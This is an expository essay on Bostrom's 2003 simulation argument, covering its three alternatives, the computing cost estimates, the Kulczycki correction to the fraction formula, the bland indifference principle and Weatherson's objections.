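# Bostrom's simulation argument: the 2003 paper, its three alternatives and its precursors

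## What the argument claims and what it assumes about minds and computers

The simulation argument concerns the future of computing and what it implies for people alive now. Nick Bostrom published it in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) while he was a philosopher at Oxford. It starts from the prediction that, if technology keeps improving for long enough, later generations will have computers powerful enough to run a great many detailed simulations of their ancestors. If the people inside these simulations are conscious, a single civilization that chose to run them could produce far more simulated people than had ever lived in its own past, and most minds like ours would belong to simulated people. Anyone who expects our descendants to do this therefore needs to explain why we should think we are among the few who are not simulated.

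Bostrom's conclusion is that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level of development become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in a simulation.

A posthuman, or technologically mature, civilization has most of the technology that people can already show to be physically possible. The argument works just as well if reaching this stage takes hundreds of thousands of years. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the whole mental history of a civilization's ancestors, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.

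The most obvious way for the first alternative to come true is extinction, perhaps through some dangerous invention, but permanent stagnation or a collapse into primitive societies would also satisfy it. The second requires more than a general distaste for ancestor-simulations, since a few rich enthusiasts could run them in huge numbers. Nearly every mature civilization would have to ban the simulations and enforce the ban, or else nearly all of its members would have to lose the desire to run them. Bostrom can imagine them losing it, since posthumans might learn nothing from such simulations and might find it more efficient to get pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly than by simulating history.

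The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. It is roughly the third alternative applied to ourselves, and the argument does not select it. The 2003 paper recommends spreading one's belief about evenly over the three. Bostrom (2008), in *The Simulation Argument*, a reply that the journal *Analysis* printed in 2009, went further: "I believe that we are probably not simulated." Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, still misstates Bostrom's conclusion as being that simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones and that you are probably one of them. The argument does rule out believing both that our descendants have a good chance of running many ancestor-simulations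 and that we do not live in one.

Bostrom first circulated the argument in a draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, dated May 2001 and revised that November. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published the finished paper in 2003 as *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, though Bostrom's own copy still has "you" in the title.

### Consciousness in a computer

The argument depends on substrate-independence, a premise from the philosophy of mind that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, whatever it is made of. Bostrom takes this premise as given, saying that others have argued for it and conceding that it is not entirely uncontroversial.

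The paper needs only a fairly weak version of substrate-independence, the idea that a mind does not have to run on a biological brain. The idea has to be true in our world, but it need not be a necessary truth. Bostrom also does not have to suppose that any program that behaves like a human, and could pass for one in conversation, would have a mind. That is the wording in the author's copy; the journal text says instead that such behaviour need not be *necessary* for a mind, which is a different point and less useful here. It is enough if copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail produces experience. The draft set that level of detail at individual neurons, and the paper changed it to synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Bostrom does not deny that chemicals smaller than a synapse affect thought and learning, but he assumes that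 they affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computation. If experience cannot differ without some difference in synaptic discharges, a simulation does not need to model anything smaller than a synapse.

Some philosophers reject this. Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that felt experience depends on electrical oscillations in living neurons, with ions moving across cell membranes. On that view, a computer could represent the oscillations without having any, much as a weather model contains no rain. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that the parts of a running computer really do act on one another, so the machine has the pattern of the oscillations as well as describing it, and that the pattern may be what matters for experience. He still considers the biological view a serious possibility. *Are We Sims?* accepts that a computer simulating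 a brain is in some sense a material model of it, but denies that this likeness is enough to support the simulation argument.

If the doubters are right, civilizations could survive, want to run ancestor-simulations and fill whole planets with computers, yet no one in the simulations would have experiences like ours. The trilemma therefore depends on this premise, for which the paper offers no argument of its own.

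### Simulations within simulations

The 2003 paper mentions that simulated people might eventually become posthuman and run ancestor-simulations themselves. The philosopher Anthony Brueckner attacked this idea in 2008. He argued that simulated people only seem to build computers, just as a brain in a vat only seems to build another brain in a vat, and that a computer that does not exist cannot produce a mind.

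Bostrom's answer relies on virtual machines, which are computers that exist as programs on other computers. A laptop can run a program that imitates a second computer, which runs a program of its own, and programmers can stack such machines as deep as they like. Every computation in the stack really takes place, in the electrons of the one physical machine at the bottom. Dreaming of writing a program doesn't execute anything, but a simulated person who writes and runs one changes what the physical computer does, just as she does by lifting her left arm instead of her right. If a computer emulation of a brain can be conscious, it would be odd to deny consciousness to an emulation of that emulation.

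Given substrate-independence, which Brueckner did not dispute, this seems to me an unanswerable reply.

The argument does not need nested simulations, in which simulated civilizations run simulations of their own, because simulations run directly by an unsimulated civilization would already contain enough simulated people. Nesting might not even raise the total. The computer at the bottom has to do the computing for every level above it, so its owners might run fewer simulations if each one required more computing power. The 2025 FAQ adds that they could stop any simulated civilization that began to use too much, in which case most simulated civilizations would never run simulations.

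### The price of a human history

The second premise is that posthuman civilizations would have computing power to spare. Bostrom calls this part of the paper philosophically unnecessary, but that understates its importance, because the three alternatives follow only if an interested civilization can run a very large number of simulations.

The paper bases its estimate of available computing power on machines that use only known design principles. Eric Drexler had outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. Robert Bradbury roughly estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and Bostrom adopts that figure.

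The demand side starts with one brain. Hans Moravec took a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers had already reproduced, the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, and scaled its cost up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Counting synapses and multiplying by how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. The senses add almost nothing, as they deliver at most about 10⁸ bits per second. For the whole of history, Bostrom assumes 100 billion people who each live 50 years of 30 million seconds:

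10¹¹ people × 50 years × 3 × 10⁷ seconds = 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life

At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that comes to 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations, and at 10¹⁷, to 1.5 × 10³⁷. The paper gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is roughly ten times too low. In the 2001 draft, Bostrom took a year to be 3 million seconds and also got the product wrong by a factor of ten. He later corrected the length of the year but not the multiplication.

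The paper says that a planet-sized computer could simulate all of human mental history with less than a millionth of its power for one second. At the higher estimate of the operations needed, the correct figure is 15 millionths. The error does not damage the argument, because a millionth of the computer's power for a year would still be enough for many simulations. That is 10³⁶ operations per second for 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or 3 × 10⁴³ operations, enough for two million complete histories at the higher estimate and two billion at the lower.

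The estimate of the brain's computing power has held up reasonably well. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) is enough to match the brain's performance, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶.

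These are estimates of what it takes to do what a brain does, though, and Bostrom needs what it takes to have a brain's experiences. If those depend on finer biology, the price climbs steeply. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists intermediate figures from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. Putting each of them through the same multiplication gives:

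| Level of detail | Operations per second, one brain | Operations, one human history | Time on one planet-sized computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (Carlsmith) | 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10³⁵ | 0.15 millionths of a second |
| Synapses, 2003 paper's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 15 millionths of a second |
| Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | 150 millionths of a second |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 1.5 × 10⁴² | 1.5 seconds |
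| Metabolism of the cells | 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 25 minutes |
| Top of the range | 10³⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁵⁰ | about 5 years |

In the worst case, a small fraction of one computer's capacity is no longer enough. A civilization with a million such computers could still run about 200,000 histories a year, so the premise holds if the civilization builds more computers. It would also need the software, which is a long way off. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes one of the largest detailed brain simulations to date, a mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The human cortex has thousands of times as many synapses.

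### Simulating only what people notice

These estimates cover the computing power needed to simulate brains, but not the world around them. Bostrom says that simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level is obviously infeasible without new physics, but that the simulators need only keep the people inside from noticing anything wrong. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. They may have to simulate everyday objects in inhabited places continuously, but they can fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. Computers are an exception because they use unobserved microscopic events to produce results that people can check, so the simulators may have to model them down to single logic elements. If someone does notice an error, the simulators can edit that person's memories or go back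 a few seconds and rerun the simulation. Bostrom thinks it plausible that, with these shortcuts, brains would account for most of the computing power needed.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza, in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), worked out what it would cost to simulate the physics instead. The calculation has two steps. A result from black-hole physics, the Bekenstein bound, limits the information that a region can hold to 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where E is the energy in the region, R its radius, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Thermodynamics then sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, for which Vazza takes the 2.7 degrees above absolute zero of empty space. The results for three simulations, in ergs (ten-millionths of a joule), are:

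| Simulation | Finest detail | Information | Energy to encode it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ erg |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg |

The first simulation would need more than 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe, which is about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg. The second would use energy on the scale of the mass of a globular cluster, which contains some hundreds of thousands of stars, and about as much again at every time step. The third would need only two minutes of the Sun's output, but it would run extremely slowly. Its grid must be fine enough to reproduce neutrinos, particles that fly straight through the planet and reach detectors with energies up to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. So fine a grid needs time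 steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, and even a black hole used as a computer, the fastest device that known physics permits, would take 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 1.3 million years, to simulate one second. (The article prints 14 million years, a harmless slip like Bostrom's.) People inside would not notice the slowness, but one of their days would take more than a hundred billion years to simulate.

The FAQ replies that such critiques miss the point because the argument never required a complete simulation. Video games already draw only what a player can see, and superintelligent simulators could invent details as people looked for them and fix any inconsistency. The FAQ also suggests that the simulators' universe might allow much more powerful computers than ours does. Vazza concedes that the result covers only universes with physics like our own. Appealing to different physics is a weaker defence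 for Bostrom, however, because the 2003 paper based its computing estimates on known physics.

The appeal to incomplete simulation succeeds as a reply to the three calculations, but Vazza had anticipated it. Vazza's article argues that many people who share a consistent world need a consistent model of it, and that once they start doing physics experiments, the model quickly grows into a simulation of the Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown (2026) replied in the same journal with a commentary that shares the article's title, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. Their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* says that Vazza asserts the step from experiments to a simulation of the Earth without arguing for it. Vazza, posting as franco_vazza (2026), stood by the result and said that it tested the versions of the hypothesis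 that physics can test.

Simulating eight billion brains at 10¹⁷ operations per second each takes about 10²⁷ operations for each second of simulated time. Vazza's low-resolution Earth takes more than 10⁸², a difference of about 55 orders of magnitude. A planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second could use about 10¹⁵ times as many operations on the surroundings as on the brains and still keep up with real time, so simulation on demand does not have to be perfectly efficient. It does have to reduce the operations needed for Vazza's Earth by at least 40 orders of magnitude, and by more if one computer is to run millions of histories.

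Bostrom doesn't show by calculation, in either the paper or the FAQ, that a program could watch every brain, foresee every experiment and keep all the invented results consistent. He points out in the FAQ that dreams fool us, but a dream has to fool one drowsy person for a few minutes, while a simulated Earth has to fool billions of people who keep records and compare them. Chalmers, writing about simulations of a single city, shows that much of the world outside it would have to be simulated too, since detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco need a detailed model of San Francisco, and video calls need somebody at the other end. That supports Vazza's view of how widely a simulation must extend, though it gives no reason to simulate the rock under San Francisco to 10⁻²¹ centimetres when a detector registers only an occasional neutrino. Bostrom could cite an engineering estimate for the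 planet-sized computer, but there is no design yet for the program, and so no estimate of the computing power it would need.

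## Calculating what fraction of people are simulated

If ancestor-simulations take as little computing power as Bostrom estimates, and the people in them are conscious, the three alternatives follow from counting simulated and non-simulated people.

Take C civilizations that reach our level of technology, none of which is itself a simulation. Let H be the average number of people who live in one of them before it becomes posthuman, or who ever live in it if it never does. Together the civilizations contain C × H people. A fraction f_P of them become posthuman, and these run N ancestor-simulations each on average. An ancestor-simulation covers everyone up to the posthuman stage, so it contains another H people, and the number of simulated people is f_P × C × N × H. To get the simulated fraction, divide this by the total number of people. C appears in every term and cancels, which leaves the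 formula in the 2003 paper:

f_sim = f_P N H / (f_P N H + H)

H cancels in the same way. N is an average over all posthuman civilizations, including those that never run a simulation, so Bostrom splits it into the fraction that are interested, f_I, and the average number of simulations that an interested one runs, N_I. Since N = f_I N_I,

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated person. A civilization counts as interested even if only a few rich people in it want to run simulations.

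The formula leaves out other kinds of simulation, which could only raise the fraction. One kind would simulate a single person in full and everyone else just well enough that the person wouldn't notice. Bostrom points out that, because an ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people, most simulated people would live in these single-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion times as many of them as ancestor-simulations.

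### How close to zero the fractions must be

Let N_I be a billion. That lies between the two million and two billion histories that one planet-sized computer could run in a year on a millionth of its power. The formula then gives:

| Civilizations that mature (f_P) | Mature ones that are interested (f_I) | Simulated people per unsimulated person | f_sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |
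| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 |
| all | 1 in a billion | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first row, 99% of civilizations never mature and 99.9% of those that do have no interest in simulating their ancestors, yet only about one person in 10,000 is unsimulated. A 99% chance that civilizations like ours die out early is therefore not enough to establish the first alternative, because it puts f_P at 0.01, and f_P would have to be far lower.

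For f_sim to be one half, f_P × f_I must be 10⁻⁹. Either fraction can be 10⁻⁹ while the other is 1, as in the third row, or both can be small, as in the fourth. Whenever f_sim is one half or less, the smaller of the two fractions is at most 1/√N_I. With a billion simulations, that is about 1 in 31,600, which most people would call almost none. With only 10,000 simulations, it would be 1 in 100, and half of all people would be unsimulated if both fractions were 1%.

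Bostrom writes the alternatives as f_P ≈ 0, f_I ≈ 0 and f_sim ≈ 1, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how strictly one reads the ≈ signs. If ≈ 0 means less than 1% and ≈ 1 means at least 99%, then f_P × f_I is at least 1 in 10,000 when neither of the first two alternatives holds. An f_sim of 99% requires 99 simulated people for each unsimulated one, so 99 × 10,000, or 990,000, simulations per interested civilization would guarantee the third alternative. A billion is about a thousand times more than that.

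### What would keep civilizations from maturing

The first alternative requires something that stops nearly every civilization from maturing, whatever its biology, politics or luck. If one mature civilization in a thousand is interested and N_I is a billion, half of all people would be simulated even if only one civilization in a million matured. The paper's example of an invention that might stop civilizations from maturing is self-replicating nanobots that feed on organic matter.

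If f_P ≈ 0, the paper argues, humanity will almost certainly fail to reach a posthuman stage, because we have no reason to think our species is especially protected. Specific evidence could change this estimate. For example, if astronomers saw a giant meteor about to hit Earth, we should be even more pessimistic than f_P alone would justify.

Bostrom then overstates what follows if f_P is close to zero. He says that we should be almost certain of DOOM, his name for the hypothesis that humanity will go extinct before reaching the posthuman stage. But f_P is only the fraction of civilizations that reach that stage, and collapse or stagnation could keep us from reaching it without driving us extinct. The first alternative also doesn't imply that we will go extinct soon.

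Evidence can change how likely this alternative is even if no one finds a simulator. In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom says that discovering a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilization would make the first alternative more likely and the other two less likely. Coming close to technological maturity with no clear danger ahead would have the opposite effect.

### Why mature civilizations might abstain

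The second alternative requires what Bostrom calls a strong convergence among mature civilizations. If only one civilization in a hundred matures, most people are unsimulated only if fewer than one mature civilization in ten million is interested in simulating history. Moral objections could conceivably produce such a convergence, since simulating history means simulating its suffering. Bostrom replies that creating a human race isn't clearly wrong, since we tend to think our own existence is valuable, and that even if civilizations agreed it was wrong, they would also have to enforce a ban.

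Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* proposes self-preservation instead, an idea from Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. Nested simulations all draw on the computer at the bottom, so the demand for computing power grows with each level until somebody stops it. Programmers usually terminate a runaway program. Simulators could rewrite the simulation instead, for example by changing its physics so that powerful computers fail, but this would spoil it for anyone studying how history might have gone. A civilization about to switch on its first ancestor-simulation therefore has to consider that it may be inside one, and that its simulators may respond by switching it off.

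Greene illustrates the problem with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate her past life millions of times, with variations. The program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run it. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and gives refraining a value of 0. Her copies have the same reasons as she does, so she should expect them to choose as she does. If she runs a million simulations, only about one in a million Margarets facing the choice is the original, so the expected value of running the program is close to −1.

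That calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which an act's value depends on what one should expect given that one performs it. In causal decision theory, the value depends only on what the act would bring about, and some defenders of that theory would find no stable answer here. The more certain Margaret is that she will run the program, the more certain she should be that running it will kill her, but running it appears safer as she becomes more certain that she will refrain.

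Unlike Margaret, civilizations would not know that running a simulation of their own means termination. Greene argues that even a small risk would be reason enough not to run one, because scientists should not run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would cause a giant implosion, its rewards would have had to be extreme for the work to continue.

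Harris adds that a civilization could be in danger even if its simulators' computers could handle its own simulations. The people it simulated might run simulations of their own, and some later level would exceed the capacity of the computer at the bottom. Simulators at an intermediate level might also shut down everything above them to protect themselves. Cheaper computers would not remove the worry, because a civilization that may be simulated can measure only the resources of its own world. Harris also answers the objection that humans already run existential risks with nuclear weapons and the climate. He replies that those are largely problems of collective action, whereas each civilization has its own reason to abstain from simulating. Harris concludes that the second alternative is highly probable and that it is premature to give a high probability to our being simulated, though we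 might be.

On the website that collects the debate, Bostrom answers that the convergence would have to be very strong. Most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilizations cared more about simulations than about this risk, or if some of their members occasionally ran simulations against the interests of everyone else. Suppose one civilization in a hundred matures, and fear of the risk deters 99,999 of every 100,000 mature civilizations from running simulations. If each exception runs a billion simulations, there are still 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one.

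Greene considers the possibility that individuals might one day be able to run ancestor-simulations themselves, and replies that they might also be able to use nanobots and other dangerous technologies. Either civilizations fail to control these technologies and die out, which makes the first alternative true, or the survivors have learned to stop individuals from using them. But an unsimulated civilization that fails to control nanobots is destroyed, whereas one that fails to control its simulators survives, because nobody can switch it off. The formula counts exactly these unsimulated civilizations, and their survival tells us little about whether they can enforce a ban on simulations.

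Civilizations also have less reason for this fear as more of them act on it. If every civilization abstained because it might be simulated, no civilization would be simulated, and one that worked this out would have less to fear from running a simulation. Greene recognizes this instability, though someone who follows evidential decision theory would still abstain. The fear may be a good reason for caution, but it is hard to believe that it would stop all but one civilization in ten million from running simulations.

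### The error in the formula

The derivation at the start of this section contains a mistake, first reported in print by Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). The formula uses H for both the average population of all civilizations and the average population of a simulated history. The two averages can differ because simulated histories copy only the civilizations that run simulations, and these may have had far fewer people before they matured than the others ever had.

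Imagine two civilizations. Civilization A has 10¹³ people and dies out. Civilization B has 10¹¹ people, matures and runs 10 simulations of its history. Half of the civilizations became posthuman and the average number of simulations per posthuman civilization is 10, so the formula gives 5/(5 + 1), or 83%. A direct count gives:

- simulated people: 10 × 10¹¹ = 10¹²
- unsimulated people: 10¹³ + 10¹¹ = 1.01 × 10¹³
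- simulated fraction: 10¹² / (1.11 × 10¹³) ≈ 9%

To correct the formula, let H_S be the average number of people in one simulation and keep H for the average over all unsimulated civilizations:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + H/H_S)

In the example, H/H_S is 50.5, so the formula gives 5/(5 + 50.5), or 9%, which is correct. The original formula is the special case in which H/H_S is 1. If civilization B runs a billion simulations instead of 10, it creates 10²⁰ simulated people, and the true fraction is again almost 100%. The error matters only if the difference in population is comparable to the number of simulations.

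Bostrom and Kulczycki first repair the argument by assuming that civilizations that never run many simulations don't have vastly more people, on average, than those that do. In their illustration, the limit is a million times as many. If the simulating civilizations have about 100 billion people each before they mature, as humanity has had so far, the others would need to average more than 10¹⁷ each to break the assumption. A steady population of 20 billion would take 100 million years to produce that many. Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species like ours would either die out or mature in that time.

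That is plausible for civilizations that die out or progress, but the first alternative also allows permanent stagnation. A civilization that stagnated with 20 billion people for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ people in total, ten times the limit. If a tenth of the non-simulating civilizations did this, they alone would bring the average up to the limit.

The second repair avoids the problem by counting only people at our place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki take the date on which a civilization first makes a processor that runs at one megahertz, which for us was in the early 1970s. They rank everyone by how close to that date they were born, and call this a person's computer age birth rank. Suppose your rank is one billion. Any history that includes such a processor and at least a billion births contains exactly one person with your rank, however long it lasts and however many people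 it contains, so counting people with your rank amounts to counting histories.

Suppose that civilizations A and B both got as far as the processor. Two unsimulated people then have your rank, one in each civilization, and so do ten simulated people. Ten out of twelve people with your rank are therefore simulated, or 83%, which is the figure that the faulty formula wrongly gave for all people.

This repair works only if we know nothing else that shows we are unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example. Suppose we knew that civilizations always begin running ancestor-simulations within a year of building their first one-megahertz processor, and that they terminate any simulated civilization that doesn't do the same within a few years of reaching that point. We have had such processors for decades and still can't run ancestor-simulations, so we would have evidence that we are not simulated.

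Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, uses a similar but looser restriction, counting only people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. This restriction is easier to grasp than one based on birth rank and serves the same purpose, because people born during billions of years of stagnation elsewhere would not be counted.

### Faults that remain

Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found that the appendix to the 2011 article does not use the factor of a million given in its text, and that with this factor a civilization must run about 0.99 trillion simulations to count as running a significant number. Wehr adds that the second repair has to compare how often people with your rank occur in simulating and non-simulating civilizations, but its stated conditions do not do this. It also leaves out evidence, such as our nuclear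 arsenals, that we may belong to a civilization that will destroy itself.

The figure of 0.99 trillion is the earlier threshold of 990,000 multiplied by a million. A billion simulations would therefore not be enough in the worst case that the first repair permits. If 1% of civilizations matured, 1% of those were interested and the others had a million times as many people, only 9% of all people would be simulated. By the 2003 paper's higher estimate of the computation required, a planet-sized computer working at full power could run two trillion histories in a year. But if faithful emulation requires as much computation as the top of the range in the previous section, a million such computers would need five million years to run a trillion. Raising the threshold also makes the second alternative easier to satisfy, because a civilization that ran only a billion simulations would no longer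 count as interested.

Wehr's objections are weaker against the second repair. Bostrom and Kulczycki already require that a substantial fraction of simulating histories contain someone with your rank. If that fraction is at least a tenth, the fraction of other histories that contain such a person can be at most ten times as large. The nuclear arsenals matter more, but their effect is also limited. If civilizations that go on to run simulations were a thousand times less likely than others to have passed through a stage like ours, there would be a thousand times fewer simulated people in our position for each unsimulated one. With a billion simulations per interested civilization, the simulated people could still outnumber the unsimulated ones unless f_P and f_I were already small.

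### Counting in an infinite universe

All these calculations assume that the number of people is finite. If the universe contains infinitely many simulated and unsimulated people, the fraction who are simulated is undefined. The 2003 paper sets this case aside, but in the FAQ Bostrom proposes using densities instead. His method uses a sphere in space and time, centered on the place in the unsimulated world where the computer running our simulation would be. The value that replaces f_sim is the limit, as the sphere grows without bound, of the fraction of observations inside it that simulated people make.

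Bostrom argues that cosmologists need a measure like this anyway, because in a large enough universe every possible observation is made by somebody, and a theory can be tested only if it implies that some observations are more typical than others. The proposal gives an answer only if the fraction approaches a single value as the sphere grows. If simulating civilizations were so unevenly distributed that the fraction kept rising and falling without doing so, there would still be no f_sim from which to derive the three alternatives.

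## From the fraction to the probability that you are simulated

The formula describes a population. If f_sim is 0.9999, one person in 10,000 is still unsimulated, and you could be that person, or even have good evidence that you are. To reach a conclusion about yourself, you need a rule that turns the fraction into a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In the 2001 draft, Bostrom took this step in one sentence: since life in a simulation feels just like life outside one, the probability that you are in a simulation equals the fraction of people who are. The 2003 paper devotes a section to the step and names the rule the bland indifference principle:

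Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Here Cr stands for credence, SIM for the hypothesis that you are simulated, and the bar for "supposing that". If you learned that 90% of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, your credence that you live in one should be 0.9. The rule applies only if you know of nothing that makes experiences like yours more common among simulated people than among unsimulated people, or the reverse.

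Bostrom's indifference principle is easiest to accept when everyone has exactly your experiences, so that you cannot tell which of them you are. But the argument also has to cover people whose experiences differ from yours, because even a billion simulated histories might not contain an exact copy of your life. Bostrom supports this broader case with an analogy. Suppose that 60% of people carry a DNA sequence, S, which has no noticeable effects and no known link to any trait. Unless you have had your DNA sequenced, you should be 60% confident that you carry S, even though your life differs from everyone else's.

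Bostrom also imagines everybody betting on whether they are simulated. If nearly everyone is simulated and people follow the principle, nearly everyone wins. This supports the principle only if nobody has evidence about whether they themselves are simulated. If 90% of people felt cold and everybody bet on feeling cold, most would win, but someone who felt warm should still bet the other way.

The last supporting argument uses a sequence of cases in which 98% of people are simulated, then 99%, 99.9%, 99.9999% and finally everyone. In the final case you can be certain that you are simulated, and it would be odd if your credence stayed low until then and suddenly jumped. This shows only that your credence should approach 1, not that it should equal x at every step, but the simulation argument needs little more.

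People often object that we might come before any simulations, so that the simulated people don't exist yet. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Bostrom on this at length in 2019. In the FAQ, Bostrom agrees that this is possible, but points out that no one, simulated or not, can tell which generation they belong to. If everybody guessed that they came first, almost everybody would be wrong. People in an ancestor-simulation also live through a history in which nobody has yet built one, so not having built one doesn't set us apart from them.

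The bland indifference principle is weaker than the premise of the Doomsday argument because it doesn't require you to set aside knowledge of which group you are in. According to the Doomsday argument, your place in the order of human births is evidence that humanity will probably not last very long. Its premise is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from everyone who will ever live, even though you know that you live in the early twenty-first century.

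It also doesn't tell you to divide your belief evenly among theories about the world, a method that leads to contradictions. If you know only that a square's sides are at most two metres long, spreading your belief evenly over lengths gives a 50% chance that they are under one metre, but spreading it evenly over areas gives 25%.

Bostrom reasons the same way when he moves from f_P ≈ 0 to the near-certainty of our own extinction. In both steps, he assumes we are typical unless we have evidence that we are not.

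### The suman

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2003) was willing to grant that simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated ones, but rejected the inference from this to a credence that you are simulated. In *Are You a Sim?*, he used an invented property to argue that indifference cannot hold for every property you are unsure you have.

Suppose that you are one of 100 people, 90 of whom are simulated, and that only you spent last night in a particular way (Weatherson's example involves baseball, vodka, a rocking chair and a stubbed toe). A "suman" is anyone who is either unsimulated and spent the night that way, or simulated and did not.

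| | If you are unsimulated | If you are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated people who had the evening | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated people who did not | 90 | 89 |
| Sumans, out of 100 | 91 | 89 |

About 90% of people are sumans either way. You don't know whether you are one, so by indifference you should be about 90% confident that you are. But you did have that evening, so you are a suman only if you are unsimulated. You would then have to be about 90% confident that you are unsimulated and also about 90% confident that you are simulated.

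The obvious answer is that your evening bears on whether you are a suman because the definition of "suman" mentions it. Weatherson replies that one can define the ordinary words the same way. If everyone who is not a suman is a "him", then an unsimulated person is either a suman who had the evening or a him who did not. This trick comes from Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet no one expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. One could say that "simulated" is a natural property, like green, and "suman" an artificial one. Weatherson thinks this makes things worse for Bostrom, because evidence should affect our belief in natural hypotheses most, and Bostrom needs "I am simulated" to be a natural hypothesis that nothing in your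 life bears on.

In a 2005 reply, Bostrom addressed both this challenge and Weatherson's views on evidence, and argued that Weatherson had misread the principle. According to Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, the two agree that the principle is reasonable only as a constraint on your credence before you consider your particular evidence. Read that way, it produces no contradiction. Before you consider your evening, you can be 90% confident that you are simulated and 90% confident that you are a suman, since most people are both. Once you consider it, if simulated and unsimulated people are equally likely to have had an evening like yours, you remain 90% confident that you are simulated, but your credence that you are a suman falls to 10%.

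Weatherson also discusses this reading and objects to the "if", because having no reason to think that such evenings are more common in one group is not the same as having a reason to think that they are equally common in both.

The suman example shows that indifference needs a restriction, but it poses no special problem for simulations. One could define a similar property from the DNA sequence, by grouping non-carriers who had your evening with carriers who didn't, and nobody would conclude that you can be confident of not carrying S. The DNA example differs in one way that favours Weatherson. It stipulates that S has no noticeable effects, whereas we can only guess that simulated lives resemble unsimulated ones. This is a fair guess for ancestor-simulations, because their purpose is to reproduce unsimulated lives. Simulators might prefer interesting people, but Bostrom considers such speculation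 too weak to matter much.

### Seeing a hand and seeming to see one

Weatherson's other objection is that your evidence may include more than your experiences. According to one form of externalism, someone who sees a hand has different evidence from someone who has a perfect hallucination of one. An unsimulated person sees real hands and so has evidence that she is unsimulated, while a simulated person only seems to have it. Weatherson adds that the objection does not depend on externalism. If your evidence is the stimulation of your eyes, as W. V. O. Quine held, then it implies that you have eyes, and a simulated person has only simulated ones.

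In a 2004 blog post, *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson argued that even if a simulated person can't tell that they are simulated, it doesn't follow that we can't tell that we are not. After four martinis you may be unable to tell that you are less steady than you were after two, but after two you can still tell that it is safe to walk down the steps. Similarly, you can tell that you are not a rock, even though a rock can't tell that it isn't you.

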